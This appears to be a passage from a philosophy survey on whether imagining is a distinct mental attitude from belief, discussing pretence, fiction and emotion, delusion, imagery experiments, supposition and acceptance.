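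But it is hard to say which desire would combine with an imagining. In Langland-Hassan's example, he watches a film in which terrorists have seized Buckingham Palace, and he feels anxious. He wants the real palace to be free of terrorists, but he knows that desire is already satisfied. He also wants the hero to drive them out in the film. On the usual view, however, his imagining is about the palace and not about a film, so it does not match this desire. Some philosophers posit a desire-like form of imagining to fill this gap.

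Langland-Hassan also argues that imaginings do not sustain our feelings about fiction. If imagining the deaths of Romeo and Juliet kept a spectator sad, she could cheer herself up by imagining that they survive. She can easily imagine this, but she stays sad because she still believes that they die in the play. One possible reply is that she keeps imagining the deaths she sees on stage while she adds a happy ending. Even if the argument succeeds for plays and novels, it does not explain why the men's hearts beat faster in Buss's experiment, because the men were not following a story.

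Moral claims raise a different difficulty for the idea of a shared code. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argues that people resist imagining that female infanticide is morally right, although they can suppose it for the sake of argument. Most false claims are easy to imagine because the mind removes from the imagined scene whatever clashes with them. If moral beliefs and imaginings share one code, the mind should be able to remove "infanticide is wrong" just as easily.

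One reply is that people's moral judgements are partly reactions to the act itself. If the mechanism behind these reactions responds to an imagined killing as it does to a real one, people will condemn both, and the resistance will result from the shared code. This might also explain why supposing is easier. Some philosophers hold that suppositions contain less detail than imaginings, so a bare premise may give people little to react to. Another reply is that people could imagine the claim but do not want to. Neither reply needs a second code, but the first works only if people do not simply look up their moral beliefs.

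### A store, a label or a pattern of use

If beliefs and imaginings share a format, something else must distinguish them, perhaps a separate store, a label or only the way the mind uses them. For example, a six-year-old who knows that cats meow can accept, in a game of make-believe, that all cats bark. She then says that a cat named Rex barks, but she does not expect her own cat to bark.

Suppose someone imagines that all cats bark, and her mind stores imaginings separately from beliefs. "All cats bark" is then in her imaginative workspace, in the same form it would have as a belief. She combines it there with "Rex is a cat" and concludes that Rex barks, while she still believes that cats meow. She would expect her own cat to bark only if "all cats bark" got into her store of beliefs.

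If imaginings are labelled, they can share one store with beliefs. The label might be a tag that changes how the mind processes "all cats bark", like the quotation marks in Leslie's theory. Or it might be an operator, a prefix inside the content, so that the child simply believes that on the pretend planet, all cats bark. Langland-Hassan (2020), in *Consuming Fictions Part II*, describes his own thoughts about Batman this way. He believes that in the Batman fictions Gotham is a dangerous city, but he would not include it in a list of dangerous cities. An operator must also limit inference, since "on that planet, all cats bark" implies nothing about a cat in Oxford. If the child forgot the prefix, she would falsely believe that all cats bark.

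Beliefs and imaginings may also differ only in how they are used, with no separate store or label for each. On this view, the child imagines rather than believes that all cats bark because she uses this content to answer questions about the planet, ignores it when she hears her own cat, and drops it when the game ends. Nichols and Stich hold a similar view, since their boxes are only patterns of causes and effects, but they expect imaginings to share one distinctive pattern. If use is the only difference, a particular state might be used partly as a belief and partly as an imagining.

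Dias and Harris's results are compatible with all three. The experimenter supplied an operator by telling the children what happened "on that planet", so the children may have been reasoning from beliefs about the planet.

Emotion may be better evidence for deciding between a separate store and an operator. With a separate store, the emotional mechanism receives "Anna has died", just as it would if the reader believed it. With an operator, the reader only believes that Anna dies in the novel, and it is less obvious why that should make her sad. Langland-Hassan answers that the reader also wants Anna to survive in the novel. The same approach removes the mismatch in the Buckingham Palace case, because the belief and the desire are then both about the film, but Langland-Hassan has to give up Nichols's simpler explanation of why fiction moves people.

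The three possibilities also require different evidence. A researcher studying a brain or a neural network might detect a store or a label before the belief or imagining had affected anything else, but could find a pattern of use only by tracing its effects.

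## Is imagining a separate attitude at all?

If a game about barking cats needs only ordinary beliefs with an operator in them, perhaps all imagining works similarly. Imagining would then be something people do with their beliefs and desires, rather than a separate attitude alongside them. Langland-Hassan defends this view. Others hold that imagining and believing are two ends of a continuum, with other states between them.

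### Pretending with beliefs and desires alone

In *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* (2012), Langland-Hassan argues that people can imagine things without a special attitude for doing so. He calls this the single-attitude theory. On this view, to imagine that a cup is full is to judge what would probably happen if it were full, using general beliefs about cups and liquids. To pretend that it is full is to use those judgements to act in ways that would suit a full cup. The pretender also needs a desire to play.

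On this theory, someone can imagine that the cup is full without having any mental state whose whole content is "the cup is full". Langland-Hassan compares this with insinuating. Bob can insinuate that the governor is a crook while believing that the governor is honest. He does it because he wants his listener to believe that the governor is a crook, and nobody concludes that he must have a special kind of mental state for insinuating. Similarly, the belief "if you had poured tea, the cup would be full" contains "the cup would be full" only as a part, so someone can hold that belief while believing that the cup is not full.

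The theory treats hypothetical reasoning in the same way. Someone who wonders what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won the World Series recalls what usually happens when a team wins: the players jump for joy, the fans cry and the city holds a parade. She concludes that these things would probably happen if the Cubs won. She has formed several new conditional beliefs without having to represent the Cubs as having won.

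The table applies the theory to Leslie's tea party, with the same green and blue cups as before. The middle column condenses Langland-Hassan's reconstruction. In that column, "acting as if" something were so means acting in ways that would be appropriate if it were.

| What happens | The child's beliefs and desires on the single-attitude theory | What the two-box theory adds |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter smiles knowingly and proposes a tea party | "We are starting a game of acting as if we were at a tea party", and a desire to join in | "We are having a tea party" enters the possible worlds box |
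| The experimenter tips an empty bottle over both cups | "If you had poured tea, both cups would be full" and "I should act as if both cups are full" | "Both cups contain tea" |
| The experimenter turns the green cup upside down | "Liquid spills out of overturned cups" and "If both cups had been full, the green one would now be empty and the blue one still full" | "The green cup is empty" and "The blue cup contains tea" |
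| The experimenter asks which cup is full | "I should act as if the blue cup is full", so she points to it | No new content, because the box has already supplied the conditional belief she needs |

Nothing in the middle column contradicts the child's belief that both cups are really empty, so she has nothing to quarantine. Nichols and Stich also accept that a pretender has conditional beliefs and a desire to play along, so Langland-Hassan explains her behaviour with only some of the mental states they use.

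Langland-Hassan's theory requires very young children to think about what would have happened if things had been different. He cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds can do this, but Leslie tested two-year-olds. The two-box theory requires the same conditional beliefs, so this age gap is not a reason to prefer it.

### Is the possible worlds box needed?

Langland-Hassan argues that the possible worlds box is either unnecessary or useless. If the child's box contains "the green cup has been turned over", she can infer that the cup is empty only if she believes that liquid runs out of overturned cups. If she believes this, she can use that belief directly to work out what would happen, without the box. If she doesn't, the box won't help her, because it contains only the premise and copies of her beliefs.

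A defender of the box might say it keeps the premise in mind while the child searches her memory. Langland-Hassan replies that people need to focus their thoughts in the same way even when nothing is hypothetical. Someone who wonders which of her old classmates is most likely to be a lawyer has to recall what they were like and compare them. In *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen*, he expands his list of ingredients beyond belief, desire and intention to include the ability to ask oneself a question. Every theory of the mind must allow for this ability, and he thinks it can do what others think requires a separate attitude.

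The argument is convincing for short inferences such as the one about the overturned cup. A long game is harder to explain this way, because each new conclusion may depend on everything the players have pretended so far. Langland-Hassan answers that the child has to remember how the players have been acting and use whatever is relevant, but does not have to put it all into one enormous conditional. People have to do the same in ordinary inference. For example, someone who hears that Bob is at the airport should not conclude that he is travelling if she knows that he works there.

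But for Nichols and Stich a box is only a shared pattern of causes and effects, so a set of memories that the child consults during the game and mostly ignores outside it begins to look like the workspace they describe. The memories still differ from a premise of the game such as "The blue cup contains tea", which is false and which she can use only in the game. They are true beliefs about what the players did, and she can use them anywhere, for instance to tell her father about the party.

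### Where the predictions differ

Both theories predict that the child will point to the blue cup, so Leslie's experiment cannot show which is right. Nichols and Stich think pretenders reason much as believers do because one mechanism draws inferences from both boxes, while Langland-Hassan thinks it is because pretenders and believers rely on the same general beliefs. On this view, people told that Bob was in New York on Monday and in London on Tuesday will infer that he flew, whether they believe the story or are only pretending, because they believe that people who travel so far so fast usually fly.

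The theories also differ about how unlikely events enter a game of pretend. Nichols and Stich attribute them to the script elaborator. Langland-Hassan thinks the player just asks a new question. If she wants a tornado to strike the tea party, she asks what a tornado would do to a tea party. This explains how she develops the idea, but not why she thought of a tornado.

Two other differences are easier to test, at least in principle. The two-box theory predicts that researchers who could read the contents of the child's mental states would find "the blue cup contains tea" with no "if" or "as if" attached, while the single-attitude theory predicts that they would not.

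The other test is whether an injury could destroy a person's ability to pretend but leave intact her general knowledge, reasoning about facts, desire to play and ability to ask herself questions. This might happen if imagining is a separate attitude, but it should not happen on the single-attitude theory. Langland-Hassan accepts that such a case could support a separate attitude, since the human mind may contain parts it does not strictly need.

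### From pretence to all imagining

Sinhababu finds the theory elegant as an account of pretence but doubts that it explains imagining in general. Daydreaming and reading novels involve little behaviour and much vivid experience, so a theory based on beliefs about how to act seems to leave out the main part of these activities.

Langland-Hassan (2020), in *Explaining Imagination*, extends the theory to such cases by bringing in other ordinary states. Depending on the context, an act of imagining may consist of beliefs, desires, intentions or decisions, any of which may include mental images. For example, a reader of a novel in which Bernie Sanders is president imagines that he is president by judging that he is president in the novel. Someone else might imagine this by wanting him to be elected, or judging that he could be. The content of the underlying state can therefore differ from what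 we say the person imagines. A child who imagines that a lump of mud is a pie believes only that it is a pie in the game, so she does not eat it.

Van Leeuwen objects that this theory gives up too much explanation just to do without one mental attitude. Langland-Hassan replies that simplicity is not the main attraction of his theory. He thinks his opponents have no real theory of imagining. They hold that imaginings guide action, track reality and produce beliefs in some cases but not in others. If imagining has so few fixed features, we can predict very little about a person from the fact that they are imagining something. Beliefs, desires and intentions have well-defined roles, so a theory that uses only these is easier to test.

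This criticism seems fair when applied to the broadest descriptions of imagining, but Langland-Hassan's own theory may have the same problem. If an imagining can be a belief in one case and a desire or a decision in another, a defender can answer each counterexample by saying that the imagining was a different state. The theory is informative only if we can tell from the context which state to expect before we see what the person does.

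### Magwitch's face

In *Imagining Stories*, Van Leeuwen concludes that imagining something about a story and believing that it is true in the story are different states. He had seen Robert De Niro play the convict Magwitch in a film of *Great Expectations*, and when he later read Dickens's novel, he kept picturing Magwitch with De Niro's face. He believed that in the novel Magwitch is a criminal, but he did not believe that in the novel Magwitch looks like De Niro.

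The difference goes beyond mental pictures. A reader of Tolkien can also imagine that Galadriel is slightly cleverer than Elrond without believing that the books settle the matter. Readers can even imagine what they believe to be false in a story. In the novel *Sideways*, Miles Raymond is tall, but Van Leeuwen imagined him as short because he liked the story better that way.

Van Leeuwen argues that the two states differ in five ways.

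- Architecture: "in the story" is part of what a reader believes, whereas imagining is a way of treating a content.
- Iteration: adding a second "in the story" produces a story within a story, like the play in *Hamlet*. Adding a second "imagines" produces a thought about somebody's imagining.
- Correctness: a reader who believes that Miles is short in the novel has made a mistake, but one who imagines him as short has not.
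- Selection: the operator determines which evidence counts. To find out whether Troy traded with Mycenae, an archaeologist examines ancient tablets, while a critic who wants to know whether it did so in the *Iliad* rereads the poem.
- Inference: someone who believes two things about a story should also believe them together. If she idly imagines Sherlock Holmes on a Vespa, she does not have to add the Vespa to her beliefs about the stories.

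He then argues that each state explains things the other cannot. The psychologists Deena Skolnick and Paul Bloom asked young children whether Batman could talk to Robin and whether he could talk to SpongeBob. The children said yes much more often about Robin. They could presumably imagine either conversation, so their answers must depend on what they believed about the characters' separate worlds. But beliefs about *Great Expectations* do not explain how someone acting out a scene can use headphones as shackles, because headphones are not shackles in that story or any other.

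Emotions seem to depend on both belief and imagining. Readers who begged Dickens not to let Little Nell die in *The Old Curiosity Shop* must already have imagined her death, but they wept most when they learned from the instalment that she had died. Imagining matters too. The neurologist Adam Zeman told Van Leeuwen that some people who lose the ability to form mental images also lose interest in novels, though not in films.

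Langland-Hassan answers that a reader who pictures Magwitch with De Niro's face has decided to experience the novel in that way. The image is part of the decision, and a decision need not match the facts of the story. Van Leeuwen objects that such images often come without any decision to have them. Langland-Hassan replies that people do not usually decide to make their decisions, so a decision that includes an image can also just happen.

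This reply removes the contradiction, but it uses "decision" in an unusually broad sense. People normally decide between courses of action and can usually give some reason for their choice. When a face appears unbidden while someone reads, the reader hasn't chosen between courses of action and has no reason to give. If decisions can be this effortless and unreasoned, they are hard to tell apart from what Van Leeuwen calls imagining.

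### Chatting dice and plot twists

Chasid (2025), in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, thinks that Langland-Hassan can deal with the differences Van Leeuwen lists. His own objection begins with spontaneous thoughts, such as imagining that two dice are chatting or that a week in Fiji has only five days. A person who has such a thought isn't playing a game, reading a story or following an instruction, so no obvious operator is available.

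Chasid argues that these thoughts do not behave like judgements. A judgement is correct or mistaken, and people make it for reasons, good or bad. If it conflicts with their other beliefs, they feel some pressure to reconsider. They can also normally state what they have judged. The person who imagines the five-day week has no reasons for it and feels no conflict with what she knows about calendars. She can report what she imagined, but not any judgement she made at the same time.

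People often imagine what they think is impossible, so a supporter of the single-attitude theory can't easily explain imagining a five-day week in Fiji as judging it to be possible. Children, for example, can imagine a flying pig and say that there could not be one. Chasid also points out that someone absorbed in a daydream in which gazing at three new moons in a row prevents cancer may feel cheerful, whereas judging this to be barely possible would not cheer anyone up. Wanting doesn't explain imagining the five-day week either, since few people have any wishes about the length of a week in Fiji.

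Langland-Hassan later added to the theory the ability to ask oneself a question, which suggests a better answer. Perhaps the person has asked herself what it would be like if dice could chat. A question is neither correct nor mistaken, needs no evidence and conflicts with no belief. This would account for three of the features that Chasid says are missing. But it would not explain the cheerfulness, and she would probably say that she imagined the dice chatting, not that she wondered about it.

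Chasid's second objection concerns stories that mislead their audience. In the film *The Game*, Nicholas Van Orton appears to shoot his brother dead, but the film later reveals that the brother is alive. Someone watching a second time knows this, so she does not believe that the brother is dead in the film. Yet she can easily imagine that he is, and she may feel dismay again.

The theory could say instead that she believes the film presents the brother as dead at this point, which is true on every viewing. Chasid answers that this belief does not explain her dismay, because she also knows the presentation is false. The philosopher Jonathan Gilmore raises a related problem in his *Commentary* on *Explaining Imagination*. Beliefs and desires about an Edith Wharton novel could explain why a reader is unhappy with how it treats its heroine, Lily Bart, but they do not seem to explain pity for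 Lily herself.

Spoilers give Langland-Hassan some support. Van Leeuwen notes that people dislike learning a story's ending early because it weakens the suspense, so their beliefs about what happens in the story clearly affect what they feel. But people usually still feel something on a second viewing, and Chasid needs only one kind of case in which imagining does something that ordinary beliefs and desires cannot. The unbidden thoughts are his best candidates. Pretence gives much less reason to posit a separate attitude, because Langland-Hassan can explain each step of the tea party without one.

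### States between imagining and believing

Jim Carrey played the comedian Andy Kaufman in the film *Man on the Moon*. A friend of Carrey's said afterwards that Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of shooting, and that on the rest he was Kaufman or Tony Clifton, one of Kaufman's alter egos. After the filming, Carrey sometimes woke up as Clifton and wondered where his life had gone. *The Imagination Box* (Liao and Doggett, 2014) uses his case as an extreme example of imaginative immersion, which also happens to children absorbed in a game.

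The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg argued in 2013 that immersion shows there is a continuum from pure imaginings to pure beliefs. As a player becomes absorbed in a game, her state gradually loses the typical effects of imagining and gains those of belief. For instance, two children deep in a sword fight with sticks strike at each other without first thinking about how hitting a friend counts as wounding an enemy.

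Schellenberg gives two reasons for this view. First, people can slip from half-hearted play into total absorption without noticing the change, just as they can fail to notice a tone rising very slowly. Second, it may be hard to say whether someone like Carrey believes or imagines that he is Kaufman, just as it may be hard to say whether a shade between yellow and red is yellow or red.

Liao and Doggett reply to the first with the example of a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers. At the start, she believes she is a mother pretending to be a cop. By the end, she is absorbed in the game and imagines she is a cop. Both the attitude and the content have changed. A continuum between the two attitudes would explain only a gradual move from believing something to imagining the same thing, or the reverse. The mother never makes that move, since she never believes she is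 a cop. Sinhababu adds that if she even partly believed it, she might call the police department to ask why it hadn't paid her.

Liao and Doggett think that immersion is hard to classify mostly for the immersed person, while she is immersed. Afterwards she can probably tell that she was imagining, and an observer can probably tell at the time. This would be odd if the state were intermediate between imagination and belief, since an orange-red patch does not become easier to classify later or for someone else. They suspect that immersion has more to do with attention, because an absorbed player stops thinking about the fact that she is pretending.

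They support this with an experiment by the psychologists Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten. An adult playing with three- and four-year-olds sometimes acted as if she had lost track of reality. During a pretend picnic, she bit into a biscuit made of Play-Doh. The children were shocked, and one asked whether she always ate Play-Doh. If they had partly believed that it was a biscuit, the bite should have seemed more natural. Carrey, too, kept track of the cameras while playing Kaufman, although Kaufman was not making a film.

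Liao and Doggett accept that some states are hard to classify, but argue that borderline cases do not justify merging two boxes into one. The causal patterns behind each box can hold even if a few states fit them badly. Some emotions are partly like beliefs, and some states lie between desires and intentions. If every such case were a reason to merge boxes, only one or two boxes would be left for the whole mind, and the diagram would explain nothing.

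The philosopher Andy Egan makes a narrower proposal about delusions. In Capgras delusion, a patient insists that a double has replaced someone close to him. One patient, Fred, asked his wife, Wilma, where Wilma was. When she said that she was Wilma, he denied it and said his wife had probably gone out and would be back later. Such patients sincerely assert the delusion, and some attack the supposed impostor, as if they believed it. But ordinary evidence does not support the idea, contrary evidence does not remove it, and it affects the rest of their beliefs and behaviour less than a normal belief would. Egan concludes that the delusion is partly belief and partly imagining. He expects such states to be rare because they serve people badly.

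Sinhababu prefers an explanation from studies of face recognition. When healthy people see a familiar face, their skin conducts electricity slightly better, a sign of emotional arousal. Capgras patients can recognise the features but do not show this response. People with prosopagnosia show the opposite pattern, responding to familiar faces they cannot identify. In one study of prosopagnosia, answers about which of two faces had been shown before were correct only 53 per cent of the time, close to chance, but the face shown before was preferred 70 per cent of the time.

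On this account, Fred sees his wife's face without the usual feeling of familiarity and comes to believe that she is somebody else. Sinhababu compares him to someone who wakes up and finds that her skin looks blue. She might well come to believe that it is blue, with no idea why, and change few of her other beliefs. The belief would also return each time she looked.

This explains where the delusion comes from without any intermediate state, but it explains less well why Fred keeps the delusion when his wife tells him who she is. Egan could reply that a state so resistant to evidence is not quite a belief, and Sinhababu could call it a belief that the patient cannot correct. Both could accept the skin measurements, so these do not decide between them. Whether the delusion is a belief depends on how many of the usual features of belief a state can lack and still be one.

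### What brain and clinical evidence can decide

Supporters of a separate attitude of imagining have also appealed to autism. Autistic children tend to pretend less than other children, and they often have difficulty with tasks about what other people believe. If they lacked imagining but had ordinary beliefs and desires, that selective loss would count against the single-attitude theory. But they may pretend less for other reasons, such as having less interest in pretend games or missing the smiles and exaggerated gestures that signal them. In 1988, the psychologists Vicky Lewis and Jill Boucher reported that autistic children pretended about as well as comparison children when an experimenter prompted them. This suggests that the children had the ability but used it less, which is consistent with either theory.

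Brain scans that compare belief with disbelief don't show whether imagining is a separate attitude, because disbelieving a claim is different from imagining it. In 2008, Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen scanned 14 adults while they judged written statements to be true, false or undecidable. An area low in the middle of the frontal lobes was more active when they accepted a statement than when they rejected it. Someone who disbelieves that all cats bark has rejected the claim, while a child pretending that all cats bark uses it to work out what Rex the cat does. To compare the attitudes, researchers would have to scan people while they believed, disbelieved and imagined the same claims.

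Other research examines how people tell what they picture from what they see, since the two are similar enough to confuse. In 1910, the psychologist C. W. Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana on a blank screen, then secretly projected a faint picture of the object and slowly brightened it. Even when the picture was bright enough for anyone entering the room to see, her subjects thought they were imagining it. Kathleen O'Craven and Nancy Kanwisher later found that imagining faces or places activates much the same brain regions as seeing them.

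In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) tested an explanation of how people usually avoid this confusion. Several hundred people watched flickering visual noise and imagined tilted stripes in it. Without warning, real stripes then gradually appeared for some of them, and the experimenters asked whether what they saw was real or imagined. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would start looking for them. People were more likely to judge the stripes real if they had been imagining stripes with the same tilt.

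Dijkstra and Fleming propose that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. Suppose the threshold is 10. A person imagines left-tilted stripes, which produces a signal of 7, while looking at faint real stripes with the same tilt, which produce a signal of 5. Neither signal would seem real alone, but their sum is 12, so the stripes seem real. If she imagines right-tilted stripes instead, the signals do not combine, and she judges neither to be real. Unusually vivid imagery with a strength of 11 would seem real even with nothing on the screen.

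Perky's result does not fit this model easily. A projected banana should have strengthened the imagined one and made it seem real, but her subjects mistook the projection for something they were imagining. They had no reason to expect a picture, so expectations, as well as signal strength, may affect the judgement.

Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for the combined signal in the brain. They scanned 26 people who were trying to detect a faint pattern in noise while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. The pattern was present on half of the trials. When people vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to report seeing it, even when it was absent. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in vision, was stronger when people judged the pattern to be real, whether or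 not it was. Activity in the anterior insula also rose when they judged it real.

These experiments compare mental images with perception, not imagining with belief. The person who steers round an armchair in the dark may have an image well below the threshold for seeming real, yet firmly believe that the chair is there. Many things people believe or imagine also have no image to measure. Nobody can picture a five-day week in Fiji differently from an ordinary one, so signal strength cannot show whether a person believes in it or only imagines it.

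## Is supposing a kind of imagining?

Anyone can suppose that a week in Fiji has five days and work out that a year there would then have 73 weeks, even though nobody can picture a five-day week. Some philosophers conclude that supposing is a separate mental activity, which needs none of the imagery or feeling that often comes with imagining. Others think it is the plainest form of imagining.

### Opening and discharging a supposition

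The table shows a supposition at work in a short proof by contradiction, or *reductio*, that there is no largest whole number.

| Line | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a largest whole number, N | The reasoner opens the supposition |
| 2 | N + 1 is also a whole number | Line 1, and her belief that adding 1 to a whole number gives a whole number |
| 3 | N + 1 is larger than N | Her belief that adding 1 to a number gives a larger one |
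| 4 | N is not the largest whole number | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | There is no largest whole number | Line 4 contradicts line 1, so she discharges the supposition and rejects it |

Discharging a supposition closes it, so the conclusion no longer depends on it. Lines 2 to 4 hold only while the supposition is open. By line 5 the reasoner has a new belief, though she no longer has a number N to talk about.

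The waiter with the tray discharges his supposition differently, by moving it into an if-clause. He adds "the cup is full" to what he believes about cups and trays, infers that the tray will tip, and concludes that if the cup is full, the tray will tip. Philosophers call this way of judging a conditional the Ramsey test, after Frank Ramsey, who described it in 1929. It fits what Swanson calls the standard analysis in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, on which supposing something means temporarily adding it to what you accept and reasoning as if you believed it.

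The test also works for degrees of confidence. Strohminger (2020), in *Book Symposium*, discusses a version by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which people take the same attitude to "if A, then C" as they take to C while supposing A. For example, someone might think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and a 30 per cent chance that it will rain and the baseball game will be delayed. When she supposes that it will rain, her confidence in a delay should be 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 per cent. On Williamson's rule, she should be equally confident that if it rains, the game will be delayed.

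The conclusions a person draws from a supposition depend on which beliefs she keeps. Say a guest believes her cup was full a minute ago, and she sees the tablecloth is dry. If she supposes that the cup did in fact tip over, she keeps her belief that the cloth is dry and concludes that the cup must have been empty. If she asks what would have happened had it tipped over, she keeps her belief that the cup was full and concludes that the cloth would be wet. The calculation about the baseball game suits only the first kind of supposing.

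In the proof, the reasoner has to keep even the beliefs that clash with her supposition, because she is looking for a contradiction. In Nichols and Stich's model of pretence, the mind removes whatever clashes with the premise. But the guest also sets a belief aside when she asks what would have happened, so only some kinds of supposing involve keeping the beliefs that clash.

### Proposed differences from imagining

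In Kind's *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination*, a logic teacher asks her students to suppose that California is further north than Oregon. They only have to bring the claim to mind. To imagine it, a student might picture a map with the two states swapped, or a driver heading north who passes a sign welcoming her to California. Balcerak Jackson's *On the Epistemic Value of Imagining, Supposing and Conceiving* (2016) also treats the two as different activities. In her view, imagining something involves simulating an experience or a point of view, while supposing it involves only accepting a claim and reasoning through its implications.

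Supposing lacks imagery, which clearly separates it from imagistic imagining. Philosophers dispute whether people can imagine without images, so it is unclear whether this also separates supposing from attitude imagining. The philosopher Brian Weatherson suggests that imaginings contain finer detail than suppositions, and this detail would not require images. However, a long chain of suppositions can be detailed too.

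Emotion is another proposed difference. Kind's logic teacher might ask her students to suppose that the classroom is full of snakes. They can do this calmly, but some would feel afraid if they imagined snakes sliding about under the desks. The philosopher Richard Moran explains this by saying that imagining can involve something like a dramatic rehearsal, while in hypothetical reasoning we only work out what follows from a claim.

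Some suppositions upset people. Nichols gives the example of supposing that someone at the table has gutted a cat and is eating its entrails. Kind replies that the disgust comes from what people go on to imagine, not from the supposition. She may be right, but her claim is hard to test because a defender can say the same about any supposition that arouses a feeling. Kind also points out that she can imagine a scientist locked in a black-and-white room all her life without feeling indignant about it. Imagining can therefore be as unemotional as supposing. Arcangeli, in *Book Symposium*, accepts that emotions can accompany suppositions but thinks the two are connected in a different way.

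Gendler's example of female infanticide shows the contrast between imagining and supposing more clearly. People who resist imagining that it is right can still imagine a society that approves of it, and an ethics student can suppose that it is right to test the idea. She might reason that if being a girl could justify killing a baby, it could justify killing half the babies in any hospital, and reject the supposition as absurd.

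Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan add a nonmoral example. They find it hard to imagine that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker is the smallest prime number, but easy to suppose it. So the contrast may be due to a more general difference between what people can imagine and what they can suppose. It also varies from person to person, and Peterson (2017), in *On Supposing, Imagining, and Resisting*, notes that some people do not feel the resistance.

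Doggett and Egan (2007), in *Wanting things you don't want*, also contrast imagining and supposing by their effects on action. Someone who imagines that she is a bank robber in a game of make-believe may point her finger like a gun at the person playing the teller. Someone who supposes that she is an elephant, to derive a contradiction, has no urge to trumpet. But someone who daydreams about robbing a bank usually doesn't act it out either. The make-believe robber's desire to play may explain her action better than the fact that she is imagining rather than supposing.

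In *Why We Need Imagination*, Kind argues that supposing cannot be a kind of imagining, because imagining is a skill and supposing is not. Some people imagine better than others, and they can improve with practice, but nobody trains to become a better supposer. Her conclusion does not quite follow, because a skill can include actions that take no skill, as drawing includes drawing a dot. Kind also observes that people can just find themselves imagining something, whereas they suppose things for a purpose. This seems a better contrast, because the thought that two dice are chatting can occur to someone unprompted, while people write line 1 of a proof only because they want to prove something.

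### One kind or two?

The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft think that imagining re-creates other mental states, so there are belief-like imaginings and desire-like imaginings. They count supposing as belief-like imagining disconnected from the desire-like kind. This would explain why supposing something usually arouses little feeling or resistance. According to Peterson, Arcangeli objects that a person would then have to make an effort to disconnect her desires to suppose something repugnant, and people notice no such effort. Currie and Ravenscroft could answer that she needs no effort because she never connects them.

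In *Puzzling over the Imagination*, Weinberg and Meskin propose that supposing and imagining use the same imaginative workspace but typically involve different mental processes, rather than looking for a single feature that separates them. Inference is typical of both, while emotion occurs in some imaginings but is unusual in supposing. The processes can also differ from one case of supposing to another. A detective who supposes that the butler is guilty may use her understanding of people to work out what he was thinking, but a student who supposes something about numbers for a proof does not.

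This approach allows for borderline cases, and Peterson describes one from teaching. A lecturer asks students to suppose that Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about colour. Then Mary leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The lecturer now wants the students to imagine what that is like for her, but it is hard to say when they stopped merely supposing.

Peterson argues from such cases that supposing and imagining are not distinct mental states, because people rarely confuse distinct states in everyday conditions. That premise is doubtful, since people often can't tell whether they are angry or hurt. They may be both, and the students might likewise be doing both, still supposing that Mary knows all the physical facts while they imagine the tomato.

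Peterson thinks imagining is a kind of supposing, rather than the other way round. In his view, people treat a content as if it were true in both cases, but when they imagine, various mental capacities also limit which contents they can treat this way. For instance, someone who has to form an image cannot form one of a contradiction.

Arcangeli classifies supposition as a third kind of imagination, alongside one that resembles perception and one that resembles belief. Like other imaginings, suppositions are voluntary and need not be true. But people can suppose almost anything, and they must then stick to what they have supposed. The student in the proof cannot decide at line 3 that N was never the largest number after all, whereas a child who gets bored with her tea party can turn the tea into soup.

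Langland-Hassan also counts supposing as imagining, but he explains both in terms of ordinary attitudes. In *Conditional Reasoning Part II*, he argues that people can carry out the Ramsey test using only beliefs.

Strohminger, in *Thinking About Supposition*, questions whether supposing something could consist in having some ordinary attitude. Peter, Amy and Bence all suppose that it will rain tomorrow. Peter judges that the baseball game will be delayed if it does. Amy disagrees or has no view about the game, and Bence stops without concluding anything. All three have supposed the same thing, but they share no judgement about what will happen. A defender of the idea could say that supposing is a different attitude in each of them. Strohminger replies that this would make such explanations too easy, since we could equally explain a desire for coffee as whatever belief about coffee the person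 happens to have.

Langland-Hassan could instead say that people who suppose something ask themselves a question, such as what will happen if it rains. But Peter's question may be about baseball and Amy's about something else, and Bence may not ask one. The objection to explaining supposition as judgement seems strong. Bence may only have thought about a possibility, though, and Strohminger is unsure whether that counts as supposing.

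The classification matters most to philosophers who use imagination to find out what is possible. Kind describes Sam, who pictures his piano where the couch stands before he tries to move the piano. Being able to imagine the new arrangement gives him some reason to think that the piano will fit, but being able to suppose that it fits does not, because he can also suppose impossible things, such as that there is a round square. If supposing is a kind of imagining, only some imaginings can be evidence of what is possible. Kind accepts that philosophers could limit their claim to those imaginings, but takes the need to do so as a sign that the word "imagination" covers several different activities.

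If "imagining" means something rich in images or feeling, there is good reason to separate it from supposing. If it covers every voluntary way of treating something as true without believing it, supposing is a kind of imagining. Supposing contrasts with belief in much the same way under either definition.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

Besides supposing and imagining, people can take a claim as given for a task and act on it without believing it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this acceptance. On his account, people who believe a claim tend to feel that it is true when they consider it, while people who accept it adopt a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer who privately thinks her client stole money can accept, for the trial, that he is innocent, and choose her witnesses and plan her questions on that basis.

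Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is also relevant. Suppose a builder tells a couple that their new roof will cost between $60,000 and $80,000. Running out of money halfway would be a disaster, so they take it as given that the roof will cost $80,000 and borrow that much. But if a friend invited them to bet on the final bill, they would guess about $70,000.

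Bratman denies that such acceptance is mere supposition or pretence. When the waiter supposes that the cup is full, he reaches only a conditional belief, and he acts on that belief. The couple, however, act on the accepted claim itself and sign a real loan.

It is therefore harder to tell acceptance from belief than to tell make-believe from belief. A child playing with a mud pie does not eat it, which shows that she does not believe it is food. The lawyer does in court much of what she would do if she thought her client innocent, and her actions have real consequences. She also combines the claim that he is innocent with her beliefs about the law and the witnesses, whereas people do not usually combine what they imagine with what they believe to reach conclusions about the real world. Someone who saw her only in court could easily mistake her acceptance for belief. It is similarly hard to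 tell whether a language model that acts on a premise in its prompt believes the premise or only accepts it.

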